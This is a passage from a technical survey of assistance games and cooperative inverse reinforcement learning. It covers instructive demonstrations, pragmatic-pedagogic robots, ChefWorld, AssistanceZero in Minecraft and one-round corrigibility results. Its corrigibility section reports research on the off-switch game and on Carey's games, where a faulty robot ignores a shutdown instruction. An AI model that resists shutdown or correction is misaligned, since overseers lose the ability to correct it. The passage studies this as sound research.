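By symmetry, she switches from the mixed pair to paperclips at θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between these two values she makes one of each.

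At θ = 0.49, for example, she slightly prefers staples. Making one of each lowers the value of her own items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's batch by 4.1, from 45.9 to 50.

This is also an equilibrium. When the robot expects her to behave this way, it infers from two staples that θ is below 41/92, and making 90 staples is still its best choice. From one of each, it infers that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, with an average of 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. The robot's beliefs change, but it responds to each of her choices as before, so the whole improvement comes from the human.

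That improvement is small on average. A literal expert and the robot together earn 69 per game, while the teaching pair earn about 69.27. But a robot that knew θ from the start would raise the total to only 69.28, so a single choice between three actions gives the robot nearly all the information it could use.

### Why expert demonstrations can be the wrong ones

The example proves a general theorem. Let π_E be the expert's policy and br(π) the best response to a policy π. Then there are games in which

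br(br(π_E)) ≠ π_E

Even if the robot expects expert behaviour and responds to it perfectly, the human can sometimes do better by behaving differently. The theorem shows only that such games exist, and in the office example the expert's choice is still the best one for about 89% of the values of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nonetheless conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, and so to violate the assumption behind standard IRL.

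They measured the effect in a larger simulation, where a robot moves around a grid. The human steers the robot for the first half, then the robot starts again from a random square and steers itself. The reward on a square depends on how close it is to certain landmarks, and θ gives each landmark a weight between −1 and 1. Both players know where the landmarks are, but only the human knows the weights.

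The robot learned by maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes a noisily rational expert. It looks for weights that would lead such an expert, on average, to spend as much time near each landmark as the human did. An instructive demonstrator can exploit this by choosing the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) records how much time the path spends near each landmark, and φ_θ is the average the robot would expect from someone with the true θ. The first term is the reward earned along the path. The second penalises paths that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets the balance between the two.

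On a map with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where the best spot was. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas, and the robot's estimate of the rewards became much more accurate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn reward functions, in versions with 3 and 10 landmarks. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. Instructive demonstrations reduced regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 landmarks, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. With 10 landmarks, they apparently helped the robot act well without giving it an accurate estimate of θ, since its estimated weights were almost as far from the true ones as with the other kind of demonstration (a distance of 13.3 instead of 15.3).

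These are large gains, but the demonstrator was a program that knew exactly how the robot learned, which a person would have to guess. Experiments show that people do change their demonstrations when teaching, but this simulation cannot show how close they come to the program's performance.

A simplified map helps explain why regret in this simulation was lowest when the robot expected an intermediate level of noise in the human's choices. Suppose there are two spots, the first worth 10 and the second worth either 9 or 0, and the human can show the robot the second spot's value only by how she divides her time. A robot that expects perfect choices predicts that she will spend all her time at the first spot in both cases, and a robot that expects random choices predicts an even split in both cases, so neither can infer the second spot's value from her behavior.

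Between these extremes, the robot expects her to behave differently in the two cases. If it assumes that she chooses spots by the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.3, it predicts that she will spend 43% of her time at the second spot if that spot is worth 9 and 5% if it is worth 0. She can therefore show that the second spot is nearly as good as the first by spending a good part of her time there. At β = 5 the predictions are 0.7% and practically zero, so she can communicate very little this way.

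### Reducing the game to a single planner

Checking the options is enough to find the best policies in the office example, but larger games need a general method. When several players cooperate but see different things, they face a decentralised POMDP, in which each player may have to consider everything the others might have seen. The computing time of general solution methods grows doubly exponentially.

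Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid much of this work with a technique from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012). The technique introduces an imaginary coordinator that sees only the information all the players share. Since the coordinator lacks the players' private information, it gives each player a rule that assigns an action to each thing the player might privately know.

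Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the reduction in search with two players who each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose between two actions. Each player has 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator can handle the two values of the shared bit separately. For each value, each player has four possible rules for choosing an action based on the private bit. That gives 16 pairs of rules per value, or 32 comparisons in total.

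In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, so the coordinator can give the robot an action and give the human a rule that assigns an action to each θ. Malik and colleagues use a cooking game in which the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. The coordinator could tell her to prepare bread if she wants the sandwich and tomatoes if she wants the soup, and tell the robot to prepare bread in either case. The coordinator then sees which ingredient she prepared and updates its belief about the recipe.

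The coordinator faces a single-agent POMDP. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward.

The reduction also means that the players don't need to remember the full history. The best action in a POMDP depends on the history only through the current belief, and the coordinator has the same belief about θ as the robot because both have seen the same things. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot acts on the current state and its belief, while the human acts on the state, the robot's belief and θ. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the past that keeps everything useful for the decision.

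In the assistance game, the human has seen everything the robot has seen and knows its prior and how it updates. She can therefore calculate exactly what it believes, and the robot knows that she can, which removes the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. The model doesn't cover cases where the human is unsure what the robot saw, such as whether it noticed her opening the cupboard.

The human needs to take the robot's belief into account. Suppose she wants one of four drinks and has only two buttons. She needs two presses to identify the drink, and the second press must mean something different from the first. If the world looks the same before each press, a fixed rule based only on the state and θ would have her press the same button twice. For simplicity, Laidlaw and colleagues limit the human to policies based on the state and θ. They cite the 2016 paper as showing that such a policy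 can be optimal, but the policy in that paper's result also depends on the robot's belief.

A drawback of the reduction is that the coordinator must choose among many rules. The number of possible instructions at each step is |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|. In the cooking game, each player can prepare one of three ingredients or do nothing, so with two recipes there are 4² × 4 = 64 instructions. With ten recipes there would be more than 4 million. Malik and colleagues later found a method that avoids searching through all these rules and also allows for humans who make mistakes.

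### Agreeing on what actions mean

The coordinator is imaginary, so the human and the robot would have to agree on its rules themselves before the human learns θ. If they could talk freely afterwards, she could tell the robot what she wants. In advance, they can only agree on what she will do for each possible θ and how the robot will respond. The robot needs to know this whole plan because what an action reveals about θ depends on what she would have done with a different θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the same point about belief updates, which depend on the human's entire policy as well as on the action the robot sees.

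Without an agreement, the players can end up with incompatible plans. In the office game, suppose the human makes two paperclips when she wants staples and two staples when she wants paperclips, and the robot expects this. Neither can do better by changing alone, so this backward code is also an equilibrium. The players earn about 68.3 per game, only one less than with the best pair, because only the human's two items are the wrong kind. But if the human uses the ordinary code and the robot expects the backward one, they earn about 24.8. If the robot instead ignored her and always made 50 of each, they would earn about 51.5.

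The ordinary code is the obvious one here, since a literal human would use it, but Fisac and colleagues' coloured buttons have no such obvious code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that computing the best pair of policies does not solve the coordination problem, and that programming both players is "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggest that the calculation could still help train people to be better teachers.

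Repeated practice can replace some of this agreement. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with many rounds, in which θ can change from one round to the next. In each round, the human sees the new θ and acts, the robot sees only her action and responds, and both then see the reward. The human's algorithm uses past values of θ to work out a good pair of policies, one for each player, and follows her policy from that pair, changing it only rarely. The robot's algorithm isn't given this plan, so it learns by trial and error which response to each human action earns the most reward, and it keeps adapting in case she changes her policy.

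Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, as the number of rounds grows, the players' average reward approaches or exceeds 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This guarantee covers the worst case, so players may do much better in a particular game.

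A code agreed in advance still speeds up learning. If the human can use a sequence of actions to spell out a new policy for the robot, the total shortfall from the 63% mark over T rounds grows roughly as √T instead of T^(3/4). By these bounds, cutting the average shortfall per round to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds with the code and about 10,000 times as many without it.

The result shows that players can learn to coordinate without first agreeing on what each action means. But the robot sees its reward after every round, which the original game does not allow, and the human has to follow a demanding algorithm that no untrained person would use.

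## Solving the game with people who reason imperfectly

Someone who brings home a kitchen robot has no prior agreement with it about what her actions will mean, and she won't always choose the best action. The coordinator's solution to the assistance game assumes that she has such an agreement and always chooses perfectly. Fisac and colleagues kept the game but modeled the human as noisily rational, meaning that she usually teaches well but sometimes makes mistakes.

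### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Without an agreement, the players have to guess at each other's reasoning. The robot needs a belief about what the human wants, and to teach it well, she has to estimate that belief. Her estimate affects how she acts, so the robot has to estimate that too, and she has to consider the robot's estimate in turn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this regress, which has no natural end, by assuming an agreement.

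Fisac and colleagues end the chain with a fixed point, an idea they took from Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching. At this fixed point, the pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, the human acts as the robot expects, and the robot interprets her actions as she expects. Unlike the teacher in Shafto and colleagues' model, this human informs the robot only as far as doing so helps her get her dinner.

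The model assumes that the human knows the robot's current belief, or can work it out from the robot's behaviour. It also assumes that she sees the robot's action before choosing her own, because people can usually tell what a robot is about to do once it starts moving.

### Four equations

The equations share one quantity, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ). It is the total reward the pair can expect if the world is in state s, the robot's belief is b, the players take actions a_H and a_R, and the human's goal is θ. In standard IRL, Q does not include the robot's belief.

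The first equation is the human's policy:

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with the value of teaching the robot included in Q. An action can have a high Q-value because it advances the cooking or because it leaves the robot with a belief that will make it more useful later.

The second equation is the robot's belief update:

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

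The robot uses Bayes' rule with the first equation as the likelihood. It is pragmatic because this likelihood describes someone who knows the robot is learning from her.

The third equation is the robot's choice:

π_R(s, b) = the a_R that maximises Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_{a_H} π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)

For each action it could take, the robot averages Q over the possible goals and the human's likely replies. It always picks the action with the highest average, whereas the human sometimes picks a worse action.

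The fourth is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a decision as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ × E[Q(s′, b′, a_H′, π_R(s′, b′); θ)]

E is the average over the next state s′ and the human's next action a_H′, which she chooses according to the first equation. The second equation gives the robot's new belief b′, and the third gives its next action.

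### Why the meaning of an action depends on its value

In an ordinary POMDP, the designer can specify in advance how informative each observation is. In the tiger problem, for example, the growl comes from the correct side 85% of the time, regardless of what the listener plans to do. A human's action has no such fixed reliability, because how much it reveals can depend on how the robot plans to respond.

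Suppose a meal is one step from being either soup or salad. The human can add spinach, which finishes the salad, or wait. If she waits, the robot can add the spinach itself or purée the tomatoes, which finishes the soup. The right meal is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The robot starts 75% sure that she wants salad, and β = 5.

We first assume that the robot will purée the tomatoes if the person waits. Waiting is then worth 1 to someone who wants soup and 0 to someone who wants salad. Someone who wants soup waits 99.3% of the time, and someone who wants salad waits 0.7% of the time. After a wait, the robot is therefore 98% sure that the person wants soup, so it purées the tomatoes, as assumed.

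Now assume that the robot will add spinach if she waits. Someone who wants soup can't get it whatever she does, and someone who wants salad will get it either way. Both therefore wait half the time. The robot learns nothing from the wait, so it stays 75% sure of salad and adds the spinach, which again matches the assumption.

Each assumption confirms itself, so the example has two fixed points. In the first, the pair makes the right meal 99.3% of the time. In the second, people who want salad always get it and people who want soup never do, so the pair makes the right meal 75% of the time.

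The equations contain the same loop. The fourth equation uses b′ to calculate Q, but b′ comes from the second equation, which uses the human's policy from the first, and that policy depends on Q. The robot's rule for updating its belief therefore has to be found as part of the solution rather than supplied as an input.

Fisac and colleagues solve the game backwards from its last turn, where Q is just the immediate reward. One turn earlier, the future values are known, and the planner looks for a policy and an interpretation that fit each other, then repeats this for each earlier turn. The method is still slow for large problems. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists believe they have no fast general solution, and Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their version is no easier in general.

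### Waiting as a signal in ChefWorld

Fisac and colleagues tested the equilibrium in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. The human therefore depends on the robot's help, but she cannot tell it the recipe.

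In one scenario, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits on the second turn. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so her waiting suggests that she wants soup. The robot then changes its belief, and they finish the soup.

A literal robot misses the hint because it assumes that the human behaves as if the robot already knew the recipe. Under that assumption, someone who wants salad could wait for the robot to add the spinach. In the one-step example above, a wait would raise a literal robot's belief in soup only from 25% to 40%, so the robot would still make salad. The human in the ChefWorld scenario takes the same actions with both robots, so the improvement comes entirely from how the robot interprets them, whereas in the office-supplies game it came entirely from the human.

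Fisac and colleagues also ran a version with four equally likely recipes and recorded how often the pair cooked the right one:

| Simulated human | Literal human and standard IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, neither pair does much better than picking one of the four recipes at random, because the human's choices are too noisy to reveal much. At β = 5, the choices carry enough information for the robot to use. By β = 2.5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair already does about as well as standard IRL does with a perfectly rational human.

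All the humans in the table are simulated and behave as the model assumes. In the right-hand column, the human follows the first equation and the robot uses that equation to interpret her, so 97% is what the equilibrium can achieve when the robot's model of the person is correct. Both the human and the robot differ between the two columns, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of the human teaching from the benefit of the robot expecting it.

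Real people cannot see the robot's belief, so they make errors in estimating it. Fisac and colleagues also treat these errors as part of the randomness in the first equation. This works for errors that vary from one moment to the next, but less well for a lasting misunderstanding. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot saw her take out the soup bowls will leave out a hint every time, and a robot that treats this as random noise will misread her every time.

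### Choosing between conventions

In the soup example, the first fixed point is better for both players than the second. Fisac and colleagues' example of the red and blue buttons is harder because pressing the blue button to mean red works exactly as well as pressing it to mean blue. The players therefore can't choose between the two codes by comparing total reward.

A small initial leaning can determine which code the human and robot settle on. Suppose the robot is 55% confident that a blue press means the blue object and 55% confident that a red press means the red one. When the human presses blue, the robot fetches the blue object because she is more likely to want that one. A human with β = 5 who expects this will press blue 99.3% of the time when she wants the blue object. A robot that knows her policy then becomes 99.3% confident in the same code. If the robot had started at 45%, the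 same steps would have led to the opposite code with equal confidence.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people choose between equally good conventions. People tend to converge on whichever one stands out, which he called a focal point. Two people who have to meet but cannot agree on a time beforehand might both choose noon. Matching colours stand out in a similar way, and Fisac and colleagues think robots will need to account for focal points to work well with people.

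Salience only partly solves the problem. If the buttons were both grey, neither code would stand out. People with different habits can also find different conventions obvious. Americans usually expect a light switch to be on when it is up, while British people expect the opposite. A robot that initially leans toward the wrong convention will become more confident in it as it reasons further.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses the behaviour of a literal human as the focal point. In the soup example, however, reasoning from that starting point settles on the worse fixed point. After a wait, the literal robot is only 40% sure that the human wants soup, so it adds spinach, and a human who wants soup and expects this gains nothing by waiting. The 2026 paper overcomes this kind of problem by modelling a robot that sometimes errs, which makes waiting slightly better than adding spinach for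 someone who wants soup.

Players who agree on a convention still have to compute good policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat computation and coordination as separate challenges, and the next advance was mainly in computation.

### Planning without the human's decision rules

Malik and colleagues found that the planner doesn't need to compare any of the rules for the human that the coordinator compares at each step. With ten recipes and four actions, there are about a million such rules.

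The method builds plans for the robot, each consisting of an action now and a follow-up plan for each thing the human might do. One plan might be to prepare meat now, then bread if the human prepares bread, or tomatoes if she prepares tomatoes. The planner works backwards from the end of the game, so before it evaluates a plan, it has already calculated how much each follow-up is worth for each recipe.

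The planner can therefore calculate what the human would do. Suppose she wants soup. The planner looks up the value, for that goal, of the follow-up to each of her four actions and assumes she takes the best one. It does the same for the other recipes. Ten recipes require 40 such checks for each plan, instead of a choice among a million rules.

This works because the human has full information. She knows the recipe and sees the state of the kitchen, so her best action for soup does not depend on what she would have done if she had wanted a sandwich. If she were unsure about part of the state, she would have to choose one action to suit several possibilities, and the planner could no longer treat them separately.

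The modified Bellman update writes this as

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ × max_{a_H} Σ_{s′} T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) × α_{v(a_H)}(s′)

Here σ is the robot's plan, α_σ(s) is its value in state s, and v(a_H) is the follow-up plan after the human's action. The state s includes the goal. The maximum represents the human's choice and replaces the search through her rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the update still finds an optimal policy, because it discards only rules in which she would choose a worse action for some goal.

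The number of options at each step falls from |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| to |A_R|, a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. In the first test, with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11. Each player had three actions, counting doing nothing, so each step had 27 times fewer options. The new method was about 3,500 times faster overall because considering fewer plans at one step also leaves fewer combinations at the next. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved games with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

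The update can also model a noisily rational human, who sometimes makes mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum over her actions with an average, weighting each action's value by how likely she is to take it. Fisac and colleagues' equations require the Boltzmann formula, but Malik and colleagues' update works with any model in which the human's choices depend on the values of her actions.

The method also removes the loop in the four equations. The human responds to the robot's plan, which specifies what the robot will do after each of her actions, so the planner can compute her behaviour before computing what the robot should believe. In the soup example, the planner would choose a plan that purées the tomatoes after a wait, which succeeds 99.3% of the time, over one that adds spinach, which succeeds 75% of the time. The two button codes would still tie. The method assumes that the human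 knows which plan the robot is following, which she would have to learn by some other means.

Malik and colleagues' solutions show how odd a computed convention can be. In their game of sandwich or tomato soup, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. In ChefWorld, doing nothing meant soup. If she always prepared bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup, her action would identify the recipe just as well, and an untrained person could guess the convention more easily. But the planner doesn't rank this convention higher, because it wouldn't finish the sandwich sooner. A sandwich needs three portions, and two cooks making one portion each per turn need two turns even if the human waits for one of them.

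The computed pair always prepared the right recipe, while a pair using standard IRL failed up to half the time. Apart from a pilot with 12 people, this evidence again comes from simulated humans.

Malik and colleagues also built the update into two approximate planners, which sample parts of the problem instead of solving all of it. One game they solved had about 10¹⁰ states, but the number of goals stayed small because the method still calculates a separate value for each one. Doing so is manageable for six recipes but impossible for every house a robot might have to help build.

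### Ten to the power of 400 houses

Laidlaw and colleagues studied house building in their version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, but only the human sees the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work.

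There are too many possible goals for any program to list and assign probabilities to, so the assistant uses a neural network to predict whether each location should contain air or one of nine kinds of block. The resulting 11,000 probabilities are enough to estimate the score for placing a block, since the score depends only on what the blueprint shows at that location. Training on a set of houses teaches the network that walls tend to be straight and roofs tend to be symmetrical, and it uses the human's moves to predict what these patterns don't determine.

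Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Working with a simulated human, the PPO assistant contributed nothing, and the best of many adjusted versions built about 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because the assistant had to learn both what the human wanted and how to help from the same noisy score. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing a block usually lost a point, so the assistant learned to do very little.

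Laidlaw and colleagues' own method, AssistanceZero, separates the two problems. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and the goal. An assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or which moves will score, so AssistanceZero trains its network to predict both and uses the predictions in its search. With the same simulated human, it built 27% of the house and reduced the human's placements and removals from 200 to 158. It did just as well when they turned off the search after training, so the benefit came from training the network with search.

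An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated human may be of little use to real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several simulated humans with these recordings. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. The simulated humans trained only to score points built too fast, finishing nearly every house within ten minutes. A network trained to imitate the recordings was too slow, completing 41% of the house in that time. The best model combined imitation with search and completed 75%, close to the 80% that people managed.

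Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the resulting assistant on 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. The order was random, and nobody knew which helper they had. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and a participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

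This is much stronger evidence of practical value than the cooking games provide, because the users were real and the houses were new to the assistant, but it is weaker evidence for recursive reasoning.

### What the larger model leaves out

In Laidlaw and colleagues' formal model, the human's action depends only on the state of the world and her goal. The simulated human they trained also remembers earlier moves, because this predicted real people better. But when it searches ahead, it plans as though the assistant will never do anything, so it doesn't outline a wall for the assistant to fill in, except where it imitates people who did so in the recordings.

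This omission makes the problem much more manageable because the assistant then faces an ordinary POMDP. It was not enough by itself, since PPO had the same fixed human and barely helped. The assistant also needed the separate predictions of goals and actions.

The 2016 result that Laidlaw and colleagues cite does not justify leaving out the robot's belief, because the optimal policies in that result depend on it. But the Minecraft results do not need this justification, because Laidlaw and colleagues modelled how people actually build, then trained an assistant to respond well to them. This requires no theorem about how an ideal human would behave. However, AssistanceZero addresses only the robot's half of the assistance game, and the human might still do better by changing her own behaviour, as in the office-supplies example.

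Leaving out the robot's belief may also do little harm in Minecraft. An assistant that misunderstands the blueprint builds a wall in the wrong place, and a person who responds only to the state of the world can see the wall and correct the mistake. In ChefWorld, by contrast, nothing in the kitchen shows that the robot is thinking of salad until it reaches for the spinach.

The corrections that impressed participants don't require recursive reasoning either. Someone who wanted a high wall would have no reason to break its top block, and the network has learned that walls are usually level, so a literal robot could infer that the whole wall should be lower. The person may well have broken that one block to teach the robot, but as Ho and colleagues found with standard IRL, a robot can benefit from teaching without expecting it.

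Laidlaw and colleagues trained one imitation model on recordings of people building alone and another on recordings of people building with a helper, then measured how well each predicted the sessions with a helper. The second model assigned only about 9% more probability, on average, to the moves people actually made. Either people did not change their building much for the helper's benefit, or nine sessions of each kind were too few for the network to learn the changes. The study did not include an assistant trained with a human who deliberately teaches, so its results don't show how much of the gap between AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0 such training could close.

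## Resolving ambiguity in a single action

Laidlaw and colleagues made a huge assistance game manageable by leaving the robot's belief out of the human's decisions. Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac keep the robot's belief in those decisions but restrict the kinds of games they consider. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, they look for games in which the human can show the robot exactly what she wants with one ordinary action. They prove that a single round of pragmatic-pedagogic reasoning solves these games, and that a robot that interprets her actions literally can stay wrong about what she wants, whatever she does.

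### The inference ceiling

In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes, goal A or goal B, and only the person knows which. She doesn't mind where the shape stands or which way it faces, so the robot can't infer the goal from her first block. The robot puts the second block on top of the first, which is consistent with both shapes. Each player then has one block left. Goal A needs both blocks at the side of the stack, while goal B needs one at the side and one on top.

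The robot sees where the person puts her block before it places its own. A literal human who wants A puts it at the side. One who wants B can start with either position, so she chooses the side half the time. If b is the robot's initial belief in A, its belief after a side placement is

b ÷ (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

This is below 1 unless the robot was certain of A from the start. Lazarski and Fisac call it an inference ceiling. The formula already assumes that the person never makes a mistake, so a higher β cannot raise the ceiling.

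More generally, suppose that k actions are optimal for the true goal, m actions are optimal for the other goal, and the second set contains the whole of the first. After one of the shared actions, the belief in the true goal can reach at most

m × b ÷ (m × b + k × (1 − b))

The ceiling is high if m is much larger than k, because someone with the other goal would rarely have picked that action. If the two sets are identical, the robot learns nothing. In Milli and Dragan's example of the walker on the pavement, k = 1 and m = 2, which is why the literal robot stopped at 2/3.

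In the block game, the ceiling can decide which shape the pair builds. The robot places whichever block is more likely to be right, and after a side placement its belief in A stays below 1/2 whenever b is below 1/3. At b = 1/4, a person who wants A cannot get it. If she places her block on the side, the robot's belief in A rises only to 40%, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If she places her block on top, the robot becomes certain of B and adds the side block, which also completes B.

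Above 1/3, the difficulty disappears even with a literal robot. The robot then responds to a side placement by adding a second side block, which completes A, and to a top placement by adding a side block, which completes B. A person who knows this can get either shape, as long as she starts B with the top block. The robot needs to be pragmatic only if it starts with a fairly strong belief in the wrong goal.

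These numbers depend on how actions are counted. If the four sides of the stack counted as four separate placements, someone who wants B would have five good options instead of two, and at b = 1/4 a side placement would raise the belief in A only to 29%. Lazarski and Fisac avoid this by treating all side placements as one action. They cite *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), which showed that the Boltzmann formula gives too much weight to options that come in several similar versions. When people chose between one route to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, 47.5% went left. A second group had two extra routes on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that 23% of them would go left, but 41% did.

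### What "incorrigible" means here

Lazarski and Fisac call the literal robot "short-term incorrigible". In AI safety, corrigibility usually concerns shutdown and repair. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014), which announced the report that introduced the idea, calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Nayebi (2025) builds this cooperation into the objective in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replacing the single reward with five terms in a strict order of priority, including deference to people, access to the off switch and the task itself.

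In the block game, the person can correct the robot only through her ordinary moves, not by pressing a button. The robot is corrigible in this sense if, whatever it believed at first, she has a move that leads it to help with her actual goal. Lazarski (2026) calls such a robot "responsive to correction" in *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton senior thesis that contains an earlier form of the result. Wiener (1960) raised the underlying worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, where he warned about machines with whose operation "we cannot efficiently interfere" once they have started.

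A robot can be willing to learn from a person and still be incorrigible in this sense. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can propose an action and let the human switch it off. A rational human switches it off only if the action would be bad for her, so a robot that is unsure what she wants does best not to disable the switch. Being switched off has only one meaning in that game, but a side placement can mean A or B, so a robot that treats it as evidence may still build the wrong shape.

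Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, similarly asks whether the human has any policy that leads to a good outcome. In Carey's games, the robot's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. In one game the expected reward is negative whatever the human does, because a faulty robot ignores even an instruction to shut down. Hard-coding the robot to obey that instruction makes an expected reward of 0.9 possible. Pragmatic interpretation would not repair such a fault, because it helps a person choose among the goals on the robot's list. Lazarski and Fisac assume that her goal is on the list and that the robot scores it correctly.

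The literal robot is also incorrigible partly because the person has so few moves in the block game. In Minecraft she could break a wrongly placed block. Lazarski and Fisac leave out strange moves, such as placing a block far from the stack, and note that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. A person might therefore stop the literal robot with such a move, though she would have to finish A without its help.

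### From a literal human to a pragmatic robot

Lazarski and Fisac score each of the last two blocks as +1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't:

| Human's block | Robot's block | Score if she wants A | Score if she wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

The recursion starts with the literal human and builds up through the literal robot and the pedagogic human to the pragmatic robot. Only the pragmatic robot acts in the real world, and the other three are steps in its reasoning.

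Suppose again that b = 1/4. After a side placement, the literal robot is 40% sure of A, so a second side block is worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and a top block is worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. After a top placement, it is certain of B, so a side block is worth 2 and a top block is worth 0. Lazarski and Fisac make this robot noisy as well, with a parameter β_R that works like the human's β. At β_R = 1, the robot places a second side block 40% of the time after a side placement, and a second top block 12% of the time after a top placement.

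The pedagogic human predicts these replies. If she wants A, she expects a score of 0.80 from starting at the side and −0.24 from starting on top, so she starts at the side, as a literal human would. If she wants B, she expects 1.20 from the side and 1.76 from the top. A literal human who wants B has no preference, but the pedagogic human starts on top because the robot then gets its own block right 88% of the time instead of 60%.

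The pragmatic robot expects people who want B to start on top, so it treats a side placement as evidence for A. It then adds a second side block, completing the shape that the human could not get the literal robot to build. Lazarski and Fisac say that the side placement has gained pedagogic leverage towards A. An action has this leverage if it is among a pedagogic human's best choices for exactly one goal.

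If the person never makes mistakes, her side placement makes the pragmatic robot certain of A. If her β is 5, the robot's belief in A rises from 25% to 86%, which is still enough for it to build A. If her β is 1, the belief rises only to 40%, the highest the literal robot's belief can reach.

Lazarski and Fisac also describe the pragmatic robot as "maximally empowering". *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures a person's empowerment by the mutual information between her actions and later states of the world, which is how much an observer can learn about what will happen from seeing her choice. If a literal robot always picks the likelier block and starts at b = 1/4, the pair will build B whatever she chooses, so her choice provides no information about the final shape. With a pragmatic robot and a person who never errs, her choice determines the shape and can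 provide one full bit of information about it.

### Why the imagined robot has to make mistakes

This argument depends on the literal robot's mistakes. Without them, the robot at b = 1/4 would always answer a side placement with a top block and a top placement with a side block. Wherever she started, a person who wants A would score 0 and a person who wants B would score 2, so neither would have a reason to prefer one position. A pragmatic robot that reasoned from this pair would learn nothing from a side placement and stay at 25%, below even the literal robot's 40%.

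The tie arises because this pedagogic human cares about what the pair builds, but not about being understood for its own sake. In cooperative inference, people favour the action that most increases the robot's belief in their true goal, so someone who wants B would prefer the top because it raises the literal robot's belief in B to 100% instead of 60%. Noise has a similar effect because a noisy robot is more likely to choose the right block when it believes more strongly in the right goal. Its belief therefore affects the score even when its most likely reply stays the same.

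The advantage that breaks the tie can be tiny. For b below 1/3, it shrinks to about 2 × exp(−κ × β_R) as the literal robot becomes less noisy, where κ = 2(1 − 3b)/(1 + b). The human's β must then grow faster than exp(κ × β_R) for her signal to stay clear. A very noisy literal robot causes a milder version of the same trouble, because it barely responds to what she does. As β_R approaches 0, her β has to grow faster than 1/β_R. At b = 1/4, κ is 0.4, and the requirements look like this:

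| Literal robot's β_R | Human's β needed to start B on top 99% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 128 |
| 20 | about 6,900 |

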